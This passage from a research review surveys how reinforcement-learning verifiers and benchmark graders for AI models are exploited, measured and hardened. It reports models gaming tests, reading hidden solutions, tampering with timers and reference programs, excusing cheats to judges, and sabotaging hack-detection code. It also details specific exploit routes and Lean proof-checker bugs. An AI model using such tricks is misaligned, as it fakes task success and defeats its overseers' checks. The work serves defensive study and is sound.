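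A verifier's initial error rate was therefore a poor guide to the outcome. In one comparison, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses the checker accepted, keeping only those on one side of the right answer. The new checker made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, especially for OLMo, probably because it taught the model to consistently guess too high or too low.

Using the exact checker for one training step in ten was enough to mostly rescue the runs that had levelled off, but preventing a collapse required using it for every second step. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. A partial repair can therefore restore accuracy without removing the habit they learned from the faulty verifier.

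### Does repairing the verifier change the model?

The most direct evidence comes from training the same model twice, once with a weak verifier and once with a repaired one. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, using logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains, some of them eastbound, and the model must find a rule that explains which ones are, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The weak verifier checks only that the answer labels the trains in the puzzle correctly, so a list of the eastbound trains also passes.

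The repaired verifier gives every train and car a new name before checking the answer. A real rule still works because the colours and other properties haven't changed, but a list of trains fails because it uses the old names.

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with a weak verifier and one with a repaired verifier, and changed nothing else. They scored the answers from both runs with both verifiers. In the run with the weak verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the weak verifier's score kept climbing while the repaired verifier's score stalled, and the difference reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the run with the repaired verifier, the difference stayed near zero. This is strong evidence that the weak verifier caused the shortcut, although it comes from one pair of runs on one kind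 of puzzle.

The same shortcut appears in released models. GPT-5 nano passed 368 of 1,000 puzzles with answers that failed after the renaming, compared with four for GPT-5 and none for GPT-4o. Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcut to RLVR. The comparison between models is weaker evidence for this, because the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two Olmo 3 models trained with RLVR took no shortcuts. Olmo 3 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B offer a closer comparison. Olmo 3.1 had more reinforcement learning and took 13 shortcuts, while Olmo 3 took none.

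*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found a much smaller effect with ordinary programming tests. The study used MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each, and MBPP+, an extended version that adds about a hundred more per problem. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 of the problems, using either the original tests or the added ones as the reward, with five runs of 400 steps for each set of tests. Zhang preregistered the main analysis, fixing it in writing before collecting the data.

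On 292 problems kept out of training, the models trained on the added tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher. The upper confidence limit was 0.75 points, well below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. The lead was tiny even though the final comparison was scored with the added tests, which should have favoured the models trained on them.

The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded attempts that passed the original tests but failed the added ones, and confirmed real mistakes in about 48% of them. Most of the others failed for reasons such as faulty added tests or invalid inputs, so the expanded test suite also needed repairs.

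The false passes stayed at about 15% of rewarded attempts during training, and the untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. Zhang concludes that training with the weak tests failed to correct existing errors but did not teach the model to exploit the tests. Two other small models showed a similar pattern. An 800-step follow-up with both also found no increase, although it could have missed a moderate one in one of them.

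Zhang's study also suggests which tests to repair first. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per problem from the model before training and counted how many passed only the original tests. These counts took little compute and were a good predictor of which problems would produce false passes in training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst problems would remove about half of the false passes.

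### Training on stronger tests

Other studies have trained models on strengthened tests and reported gains. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 17,861 software repair tasks from public training sets and found that nearly a third gave full reward to a plausible but wrong patch. They strengthened the tests for such tasks and compared models that differed only in their training data. Models trained on the stronger tests did better on unseen problems, even though they appeared to master fewer of their training tasks.

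The headline results don't isolate the effect of the tests. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified after training on one public dataset with its original tests, and 65.0% after training on a curated selection from three. The second run also used different tasks and, in some cases, rewritten instructions, so the whole three-point gain can't be attributed to better tests.

Liu and colleagues also found a fault outside the test suites. The software that turns a model's text into commands often silently corrects malformed commands, so attempts containing them could still earn the reward. In a long run on 160 tasks, the reward levelled off at 74.5% and later collapsed as formatting problems appeared. When the researchers also checked the raw text and gave malformed attempts no reward, the reward did not collapse.

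Some gains in this area are very small. In *Code-A1* (2026), one model learned to write tests that expose another model's mistakes. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 56.75% on three coding benchmarks when trained on those tests, compared with 56.23% when trained on tests written by people. This half-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Stronger tests also make a training run look worse while it is under way. In *EvolveCoder* (2026), the share of programs that passed on the first attempt fell from 43.80% to 31.22% over four rounds of strengthening the tests. Stronger tests could cause such a fall by catching more wrong programs or by rejecting some correct ones. A developer who watches only the training reward could therefore mistake a successful repair for a failure. Comparing a run on the old tests with a run on the new ones requires separate problems and a verifier that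 neither run trained on.

### Why both small and large effects can be right

Helff and colleagues' results conflict with Zhang's less than they first appear to. The 3.5-point difference in the train puzzles is between the reward a model received and the reward it should have received. The closest figure in Zhang's study is the 8.37 points of extra training reward, not the 0.20 points, which measure the loss of ability on new problems.

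A faulty verifier can inflate reward without much loss of ability if the model would have learned little from a better verifier in the same time. Zhang's main model gained less than three points on unseen MBPP problems with either set of tests, so the weaker tests could have reduced its improvement only slightly. A larger model or a longer run might have gained more from the stronger tests, so the loss from using the weaker ones could have been larger.

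The shortcuts also differed in whether they carried over from one problem to the next. Listing the eastbound trains works on every puzzle and is easier than finding a rule, so each success makes the same trick more likely on the next puzzle. The false passes in MBPP came from unrelated gaps in separate tests, so a mistake that passes in one problem, such as mishandling a rare input, doesn't help with another. On the problem with the most confirmed errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, which suggests that the model had not settled on a trick.

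A short trial run therefore can't show that a verifier is safe to train on. The shortcut in the train puzzles appeared only halfway through training, and a run that stopped at step 200 would not have shown it. Developers have most reason to worry about flaws that let one simple method pass many tasks, such as a flaw in a shared harness. Fixing those should change the trained model more than fixing the same number of isolated flaws.

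### From reward hacking to wider misbehaviour

A model that learns to cheat on its training tasks may also start to behave badly elsewhere. The main evidence is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 study from Anthropic. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training, which they chose because those cheats worked there.

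The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to do things training had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs.

Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts fixed only part of this. The model behaved well in conversations that resembled those prompts but still misbehaved on agent tasks, so a developer who tested only the chat behaviour would have thought the problem was solved.

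Preventing the reward hacking also prevented the wider misbehaviour, which is a reason to repair verifiers even when the effect on test scores is small. When the training prompt described the hacks as acceptable, the model still used them, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. That misbehaviour seems to come more from learning to do something the model treats as forbidden than from the wrong code itself.

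If so, many false acceptances should carry less of this risk. Zhang points out that the wrong programs in MBPP read like honest attempts rather than deliberate cheating, though the study didn't test whether that protects the model. Anthropic's result also doesn't show how often the problem arises in normal training, because the researchers gave the model knowledge of the hacks and chose environments where those hacks would work.

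## Measuring how exploitable a verifier is

To measure how exploitable a verifier is, researchers usually tell an agent to pass it without doing the task, then count the passes. That count is too high, because an agent told to cheat sometimes solves the task instead. When Zeng and colleagues audited 1,860 terminal tasks, 4,848 attacks passed the verifier, but an AI judge classed only 75% of them as hacks.

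An audit needs a rule for deciding which passes are exploits. Researchers can ask an AI judge to read the run, execute the result alongside the reference solution, or design tasks that make cheating easy to detect.

### Asking an AI judge

An AI judge reads the record of the attack, the reward and the verifier's output, then decides whether the agent did the task. Zeng and colleagues' rubric has separate labels for an honest solution, a successful hack, an exploit that the verifier blocked, and an attacker that ran out of time. An AI judge works on almost any task, even one without a reference solution.

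The manual check of 49 hacked tasks covered only tasks where the judge had already confirmed a hack, so it could not show how many hacks the judge had missed. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) provides a better test because it used thousands of runs known to be cheats. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, as judges, caught 86–89% of the cheats on short programming problems but only 42–65% on tasks in large codebases.

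In some of the missed cheats, the agent gave a plausible excuse. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop a database tool from relying on an outdated setting, but a faulty test required the old behaviour. The agent satisfied the test and described the result as backward compatibility, and the judge accepted that explanation. Newer judges may do better, but any judge that relies on the agent's explanation can be misled in this way.

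### Running the result against the reference

A more direct check is to run the agent's solution and the reference solution on the same inputs. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) first uses a text comparison to remove patches that copy the reference fix. For each remaining patch, a model writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and the script runs on both solutions.

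A difference between a patch's behaviour and the reference solution's does not prove that the patch is wrong, because the reference also makes choices that the instruction leaves open, such as the order of a list. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) describes three nested sets of behaviour. The tests check part of what the instruction requires, and the reference does everything required plus some incidental things. A patch is at fault only if it breaks a requirement. An earlier study that compared patches with references could confirm a fault in only 28.6% of the differing patches it reviewed.

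TestJack rejects a passing patch only if it can produce a new test that the reference passes, that the patch fails, and that checks behaviour the instruction asks for. Running the test on the reference guards against faulty tests. A second model decides whether the instruction asks for the behaviour, and it may not infer requirements from the reference.

One task's official test checked only that a compressed file was smaller than another. Gemini 3.1 Pro cut bytes off the end of the file to make it small enough, which left it unreadable. A test that decompresses the file exposes the problem.

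Yao and colleagues also applied this method to runs in which nobody had told the agents to cheat. TestJack rejected 1,545 of the 4,487 passing runs (34.4%) on five coding benchmarks. That lowered the share of runs counted as solved from 50.6% to 33.2%. The rejected runs include honest mistakes as well as reward hacks.

Even with execution, somebody has to decide which differences matter, and that decision can change the result greatly. On DeepSWE, one of the five benchmarks, TestJack rejected 43.5% of passing runs. Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches from the same benchmark and confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. The two studies used different models and runs, but they may have found differences at similar rates. In Rajan's sample, 542 patches (40%) behaved differently from the reference on something the instruction stated. Two AI reviewers agreed that 47 of those were wrong, and a stricter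 AI review confirmed 12, which Rajan describes as a lower bound. Most of the gap between the two studies therefore probably comes from how much proof each required before counting a patch as wrong.

### Building tasks that expose cheating

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini avoided the question of intent by changing the tests in programming tasks to contradict the instructions, so that nobody could pass honestly. In some tasks they altered one expected answer, so a test might require a function to return 5 where the instructions imply 4. In others they kept the original test and added a copy that contradicted it. They told agents to follow the instructions and to stop if a test was wrong, so any pass counts as cheating.

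A language model wrote the changes, and some of them did not make the task impossible. For the tasks based on SWE-bench, the researchers ran the original fix and an empty patch against each altered test suite and discarded any change that let either pass. This removed 8.8% of the single-answer changes and 3.4% of the contradictory ones. The tasks based on LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter problems, had no standard solutions, so the researchers did not run this check on them.

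GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks that had one altered answer, but on only 2.9% of the equivalent LiveCodeBench tasks. On the LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* keeps its 89 tasks solvable and adds a folder to each that contains the reference solution and the tests. A file watcher records any access to these files, which removes the need for a judge. Because this method detects only the planted hacks, the rates are lower bounds on reward hacking. A recorded access shows that the agent opened a file, but not that it used the contents.

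With no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of runs. A general warning against unintended solutions reduced this to 15.9%, and an instruction not to read solutions or tests reduced it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro still opened them in 16.3% of runs when the prompt forbade reading the folder. The rates without a warning are harder to interpret because the paper says a note in the folder indicates that agents should not explore it, but the note it reproduces only describes the contents. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report, and offered to redo the work without them.

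Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench and ImpossibleBench measure how readily a model cheats when it can, not how many exploitable flaws an existing verifier has. How often a model cheats also depends on the flaw available to it. Of four models tested on both benchmarks, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench and least often on ImpossibleBench. To find out how exploitable a particular verifier is, researchers still have to attack it and check whether the solutions it accepts are correct.

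### An audit of SWE-bench Verified

Rajan used a model to attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, the model received the bug report, the tests that a fix must pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, labelled as the answer it must not give. It proposed up to three patches, and Rajan ran those that the model was fairly confident would pass.

Claude Sonnet 4 passed the tests on 14 tasks. On three of them, its only passing patches were the reference fix, sometimes copied line for line. On the other 11 tasks, or 22.4%, the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix. If the audit had not compared patches with the reference fix, its figure would have been 28.6%.

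Rajan then repeated the attack with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, using three runs with the reference excerpt and three without. The table gives the share of the 49 tasks, averaged over the three runs for Sonnet 5.5.

| Attacker | Any patch passes | A passing patch behaves differently | It differs on a case the bug report states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 28.6% | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65.3% | 57.8% | 21.8% |
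| Sonnet 5.5, reference fix withheld | 49.0% | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The measured rate more than doubled with the stronger model, although the tests had not changed. Showing the model the reference fix also made a large difference, probably because it could then tell what to avoid. When Rajan withheld the fix, 28 of the model's 91 passing patches (31%) were the reference fix, compared with 6 of 141 (4%) when he showed it. The model described one of these supposed exploits as a "minimal true fix". For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes the tests may be the correct one. The model may also have memorised some of the fixes, since SWE-bench Verified is public.

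The right-hand column is the safer estimate of how many tasks accept wrong work, because some patches in the middle column differ from the reference only in cases the bug report never mentions. For example, one patch handled an empty list, as the report asked, while the reference handled every kind of empty collection. Rajan read Sonnet 4's patches and found one that was clearly a hack in 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%). Nobody read Sonnet 5.5's patches this way. The tasks came from only two software projects, so the rates may not hold for the rest of the benchmark.

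Rajan also tried to confirm the audit using public leaderboard results. Across 134 submissions, agents' pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had hacked than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap reflects how easy the tasks are to pass, rather than weak tests inflating scores, because the gap was almost as large, at 27.1 points, for all the tasks Sonnet 5.5 had passed, whether or not it had hacked them. Combining the three attack runs left some evidence of an extra effect from weak tests, but it was modest.

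An exploitability rate depends on both the verifier and the attacker. Rajan recommends naming the attacker and repeating the runs. A verifier can still be flawed when the measured rate is zero. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific computing tasks, an agent that spent up to an hour attacking each task passed none of the 61 it finished. Rajan then corrupted the reference outputs for 40 of the benchmark's tasks and submitted them to the verifiers, and five verifiers accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. One of them checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it missed that other values had been erased.

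### Wrong fixes in training data

In addition to testing what an attack could get a verifier to accept, Rajan examined what verifiers had already accepted, using the released training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent. Its developers had fine-tuned it on 5,016 runs, selected because their patches passed the tests.

Rajan compared 873 of these patches with the reference fixes, using one patch per task from 12 code repositories:

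- 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the reference on at least one input.
- 169 (19.4%) did so on a case described in the bug report.
- 60 (6.9%) were wrong fixes, according to an AI review of those 169.

Most of the other differences in the 169 were harmless, such as formatting changes. In 15 cases, the agent's patch followed the bug report more closely than the reference did. The wrong fixes included a patch that made an exception for the exact path used in the test, and another that matched the test's random numbers to answers in a table. A third removed security checks from a login system.

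The 6.9% rate depends on which model reviews the patches. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 patches judged wrong and called another 32 wrong, so the rate is 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if either is enough. No person labelled any of the patches. Rajan had also excluded patches identical to the reference from the 873, so the share of wrong patches among all rewarded patches would be slightly lower.

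Rajan's method found lower rates of wrong fixes in two other public training sets, 5.4% of the patches checked from R2E-Gym and 2.3% of those from Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces. The checks differed, so the ranking of the three sets is uncertain. All three rates are far below the 57.8% from the strongest attack, as one would expect when agents are trying to fix the bug.

### What the attacker knows

Zeng and colleagues measure attacks under three conditions. In a blind attack, the agent knows the task and is told to cheat but cannot see the verifier. In a hinted attack, the agent also gets descriptions of known exploits, eight of them for terminal tasks. In a verifier-aware attack, the agent can read the verifier's source code and the output specification instead of those descriptions.

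On 102 unmodified Terminal-Bench tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 23.2% of blind attacks and 83.3% of verifier-aware ones. The researchers chose tasks they already knew to be hackable, so neither figure estimates how common hackable tasks are, but the difference shows how much a blind attack can miss. The blind rate is closer to what an agent might do in a normal evaluation, while the verifier-aware rate is a better guide to what might be found by a more capable attacker or a model that has learned about the verifier over many training attempts.

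When the reward is a number, researchers also have to decide how high it must be for an attack to count as successful. For KernelBench, Zeng and colleagues count an attack only if the reported speedup is at least tenfold and a judge confirms that the agent cheated.

### Success per trial and per task

The attack success rate per trial is the share of all attacks that succeed. The rate per task is the share of tasks on which at least one attack succeeds, so it can rise with every extra attack. Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28 or 29 of the 49 tasks in each of Rajan's three runs, and 35 in at least one run.

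If every attack had the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others, the rate per task after *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

After hardening the 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, Zeng and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 make three blind attacks on each. It succeeded in 12.1% of trials. If the trials were independent, it would be expected to succeed at least once on 1 − 0.879<sup>3</sup>, or 32.1%, of tasks, but it did so on only 17.6%.

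The formula fails because some tasks are much easier to hack than others. Opus 5 succeeded in about 37 of 306 attacks (12.1%), and those successes were all on 18 of the 102 tasks (17.6%). It succeeded in about two-thirds of its attacks on those 18 tasks and in none of its attacks on the other 84. If each success had been on a different task, the rate per task would have been about 36%.

Ordinary success clusters in the same way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 solved about a third on every attempt and another third on none.

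Clustering means 306 attacks on 102 tasks provide less evidence than attacks on 306 different tasks would. It also means the success rate per trial can stay the same while the rate per task changes. On the unmodified tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 23.2% of trials both with and without hints, but the hints spread its successes over more tasks, raising the rate per task from 37.3% to 46.1%.

The exploit rate per trial is more useful for estimating how far exploits could inflate an average score, while the rate per task is more useful for deciding how many verifiers need repair. The rate per task also matters more for training, because a model may attempt the same task many times and a single rewarded exploit can start to reinforce the behaviour.

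### How cheating distorts a capability score

After evaluators identify the cheating runs, they still have to decide how to score them. METR (2026) faced this problem in June, when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model is expected to complete with 50% probability.

METR normally runs each task six times. AI models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them. Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. In another, it recovered hidden source code that described the expected answer.

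| How METR scores the cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each choice depends on an assumption about what the model could have done honestly. Scoring a cheating run as a failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task without the shortcut. Scoring it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving the runs out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the interval is so wide.

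The choice also affects how Sol compares with other models. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the 11.3-hour estimate puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest estimate is more than 20 times longer, far above the 16 hours beyond which METR considers its tasks unreliable.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research work, but it based that conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied.

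## Separating the grader from the agent

When an agent and its grader share a container, restoring the important files before grading is not enough, because the designer has to think of every file that matters. Wang and colleagues beat SWE-bench Verified using a file that the benchmark did not reset.

A safer design runs the grader in a sandbox that the agent has never touched and copies in only the files the task requires. Harbor (2026) added this option to its framework in May. The task's author lists the files to copy, and Harbor grades them in a second sandbox, which can have its own preinstalled software and run without internet access.

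In the sales example, the author would list only the repaired program. The grading sandbox would hold its own copies of the sales records and the expected totals, so any changes the agent had made to the originals would not affect the grade.

### Working out which files to copy

Zeng and colleagues convert existing tasks to this design automatically, in five steps:

1. Run the reference solution in a disposable container.
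2. Compare that container's files with an untouched copy and record what changed. Note which paths the tests mention, and ignore temporary files and installed packages.
3. Use the results to write a first output specification, the list of files that may pass to the grader. It usually includes the whole working directory and a few paths outside it.
4. Build the grading sandbox from the task's original image and add the verifier. The container where the reference solution ran is unsuitable because it already holds a finished answer.
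5. Have an agent attempt the converted task, with the reference solution available as a hint. Exclude the task if the agent can't pass.

The first list is deliberately broad, since an honest agent may need files that the reference solution never created. But it also lets in files the agent should not control. If the sales task copied the whole working directory, the agent could leave the program broken and edit the sales records until the program produced the right totals.

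In a task based on a bug in Astropy, an astronomy library, the agent's tests were copied to the grader along with its code and could replace the genuine tests. A later repair copied only the file with the agent's bug fix and added the grader's own tests.

A list of files to copy can also be too short. In a task that asked for an image classifier, one proposed repair copied only the expected outputs, and an honest solution failed because its launcher needed a program file that was not on the list.

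### What separation blocks

Zeng and colleagues measured the effect of separation on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. They also ran their attack-and-repair loop with and without separation. The table gives Claude Opus 5's results as a share of trials.

| Version of the tasks | Hinted attacks succeed | Blind attacks succeed | Verifier-aware attacks succeed | Honest runs pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.4% | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
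| Separation only | 18.3% | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Repair loop only | 82.0% | 33.3% | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| Separation and loop, output specification frozen | 14.1% | 24.2% | 86.6% | 93.8% |
| Separation and full loop | 5.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

The success rate of hinted attacks fell most because all eight hints describe how to tamper with the grader's surroundings. Most involve replacing a program the verifier relies on, such as the shell, and one involves leaving a process running in the background. None of these changes carry over to a fresh sandbox. After separation, hinted attacks succeeded less often than blind ones, so the hints seem to have misled the attacker.

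Blind attackers can still try other methods, such as submitting a program that doesn't do the task but happens to pass the tests. Separation doesn't block such a program, because it is the kind of file the grader is supposed to receive. On 155 tasks from SETA, separation lowered Opus 5's blind success rate only from 90.1% to 62.8%, probably because more of those tests check too little.

Separation barely affected verifier-aware attackers, because they know which files will pass to the grader and can tailor those files to the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's verifier-aware success rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 82.4% to 89.9% with separation.

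Separation alone worked far better against hinted attacks than up to 15 rounds of repairs in a shared container did, and about equally well against blind attacks. Neither had much effect on verifier-aware attacks on its own, but together they cut the success rate of those attacks by more than a third.

Much of the combined benefit depended on letting the loop edit the output specification, which lists the files passed to the grader. When Zeng and colleagues froze the specification at its first version, the loop could still patch the tests but could not stop unnecessary files from reaching the grader. Verifier-aware attacks then succeeded in 86.6% of trials, compared with 63.1% when the loop could edit the specification.

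Separation did not make the 102 tasks harder for honest agents. But the study had already excluded tasks that failed the solvability check, so it can't show how often automatic conversion breaks a task. Of 241 hackable SETA tasks, only 155 passed the checks after conversion. Some of the other 86 may have been too hard for the agent that attempted them.

### When the grader has to run the agent's code

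In the sales example, the grader still has to run the agent's program. Although the sandbox is clean at first, the program may be able to interfere with whatever else is there once it starts. The problem is more serious for GPU kernels, because the only way to measure a kernel's speed is to run it.

For KernelBench, Zeng and colleagues separated both the verifier and the timer from the submitted code. A profiler in another process measures the work done on the graphics processor, so the submitted code can't simply replace the timing function. On 53 tasks, these changes cut Opus 5's blind success rate from 93.1% to 3.1% and its hinted rate from 67.9% to 3.8%. Its verifier-aware rate fell only from 98.1% to 92.5%.

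The reference program also needs protection. Because the reward compares its running time with the submission's, a submission can raise its score by slowing the reference down. One attacker in the study by Zhong and colleagues did this and earned a reported speedup of 93,862 times. Running the two programs in separate processes prevents the submission from altering the reference in memory.

Separate processes can still share files. In a task that asked for a faster way to average a large array, Zeng and colleagues' attacker changed the reference program's source file while the submission was running. The repair was to run the submission in its own directory, as a user with few privileges, and to keep the reference file where that user could not change it. An earlier repair had run the submission before the reference program, so that the reference's answers did not yet exist.

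The same task showed why the grader needs fresh inputs. At first, the verifier checked the submission's answers before timing it, so the submission could return correct answers during the check and zeros during the timed runs. The next version checked every timed answer but reused the same input, so the submission could calculate the answer once and return a stored copy. The final version generated a new input for each run and gave both programs the same sequence of inputs. Each input took up about 8 gigabytes, so the verifier had to create and delete them one set at a time.

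Opus 5 still evaded the profiler by moving the calculation to the CPU, because the profiler measured only work on the GPU. Measuring total elapsed time from outside as well should expose this, though elapsed time is a noisier measure of a kernel's speed.

Isolation can also break honest submissions. One defence in Zhong and colleagues' study started a new thread, a separate line of execution, for every timed run. Some honest kernels set up a connection to Nvidia's matrix library once and reused it, but the connection stopped working in the next thread. At one stage the verifier accepted 94% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest kernels but only 22% of those from Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to set up its own connection. After an automated edit relaxed this defence and one other, the verifier accepted 92% of Opus 4.7's honest kernels and still blocked every attack in the test set.

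### Proof checkers and their small trusted core

A proof checker's verdict depends on much less than a test suite's, which depends on the tests, the programs that run them and the machine they run on. Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks every step of a proof. If the kernel works correctly and accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, the assumptions accepted without proof, so nobody has to trust the person, AI system or other tools that produced it.

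A Lean file can also contain programs that help build the proof, and these run while Lean processes the file. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead. For possibly malicious proofs, it recommends a tool called comparator, which checks an exported copy of the finished proof.

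A kernel bug from July 2026 shows why separating the grader from the agent helps. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a malicious program could use the bug to prove any theorem, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. People who checked proofs with comparator were safe.

A proof can pass even a perfect kernel when the formal statement does not mean what its author intended. The university lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* calls the match between statement and intent the one thing a proof assistant cannot guarantee. For example, the author might accidentally assume that a number is both greater than 10 and less than 5. No such number exists, so any conclusion about it has a valid proof. An agent that notices the mistake can collect the reward without solving the intended problem. Separation can stop the agent from changing the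 statement, but a person still has to check that the statement is right.

A proof can also add its own axioms. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* explains that a false axiom undermines every proof that depends on it, so Lean records which axioms each proof uses. The grader should compare this record with a fixed list of permitted axioms. Some proof methods create new axioms with predictable names. The documentation for Axiom Math's *verify proof*, a proof-checking tool, warns against permitting axioms by name pattern in untrusted code, because an attacker can give a false axiom a matching name.

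The software around the kernel can fail too. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits showed that Lean could mark a nonsensical proof as checked. The kernel's logic was sound, but a function that cuts up strings had a bug. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers fixed it in a test release of 4.34.0.

### A kernel bug and its repair

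On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted the proof although it was invalid. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a plainly false statement and reported the bug in Lean. The developers posted a fix within an hour, according to their postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

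Lean's kernel had a bug that dropped certain arguments from one kind of nested definition before checking them, so an invalid argument in the right place could lead the kernel to accept a false proof. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the error, but a program could bypass it and send the definition straight to the kernel. The repair made the kernel check those arguments and did not require a change to the underlying theory.

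The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that Comparator gave no protection this time. The invalid argument was part of the proof itself, so the exported copy still contained it. Separation has the same limitation on Terminal-Bench, where a clean sandbox does not help if the grader wrongly accepts a file it is supposed to receive.

A second, independently written checker offers better protection against such bugs. Nanoda, an independent version of the kernel, did not have this bug, but a week-old copy of it still accepted the false proof because of an unrelated bug that its developer had just fixed. Independent checkers can also share a mistake. Lean4lean had the same bug as the kernel because it had copied the kernel's handling of these definitions. In a later case described in the Lean Language Reference, both nanoda and the official kernel accepted a false proof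 that the developers believe lean4lean would have rejected. Using several up-to-date checkers is therefore safer than relying on one.

### Tasks with no evidence to copy

Separation works best when the result of a task is a file. Harbor's separate sandbox does not receive running processes, so a task that requires a working web server needs a different kind of check. The grader can start the server from the copied files, but this does not show whether the agent left it running. The task could instead require the agent to save a status report, but the grade would then depend on a file that the agent wrote.

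Evidence from outside the agent's container is harder for the agent to fake. When a task uses a separate grader, the training library from Prime Intellect, an AI company, stops the agent's container and then collects evidence from the services that ran alongside it. For example, a database in its own container could supply a record of the requests it received. This record is useful only if the agent could not edit it.

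Some tasks leave no useful evidence that the grader can check. In Zhong and colleagues' secure-deletion task, for example, the agent must overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Tests run in the container can't inspect the physical disk, so even stricter tests in a fresh sandbox would show only that the file is gone. A log written by the agent would not be reliable evidence of the overwriting.

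Zhong and colleagues conclude that such tasks need a different evaluation set-up. One option would be to put the file on a virtual disk that the grader can inspect directly. That could show whether the old contents were still recoverable, but not how many times the agent had overwritten them. Counting the overwrites would require recording every write to the disk from outside the agent's control. If that is too much work for one task, the task's author can ask only for the file to be deleted, which the grader can check, or drop the task.

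## The attack-and-repair loop, step by step

A separate grader still accepts any submission that passes the tests, so weak tests also need repair. Finding the weaknesses by hand is slow, and a repair can leave other exploits open or create new ones. The attack-and-repair loop gives this work to AI agents. An attacker looks for a way to earn the reward without doing the task, a fixer changes the verifier so that the exploit fails, and a solver does the task honestly to check that it can still be done. The attacker then tries again on the repaired verifier.

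Wang and colleagues compare this to a generative adversarial network, in which two neural networks improve by training against each other. Unlike such a network, the loop doesn't train any models and changes only the verifier and its surroundings.

### The algorithm

Zeng and colleagues harden one task at a time. In outline, their loop works like this:

Before the loop starts, grading is moved to a separate sandbox. As a precheck, a solver attempts the task with the reference solution as a hint. If the solver fails, the task is excluded.

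REPEAT until the round limit or another stopping rule applies
  1. Attack. The attacker reads the verifier and tries to earn the
     reward without doing the task.
  2. Judgment. A judge decides whether a rewarded attempt was an
     exploit or honest work. If it was honest, start the next round.
  3. Repair. The fixer edits a copy of the task to block the exploit.
  4. Validation. Check that the repair is sound and that honest
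     solutions still pass.
  5. If the copy passes, make it the current version and start the
     next round. If it fails, return to step 3 with the reasons.
     After several failures, keep the current version and start
     the next round.
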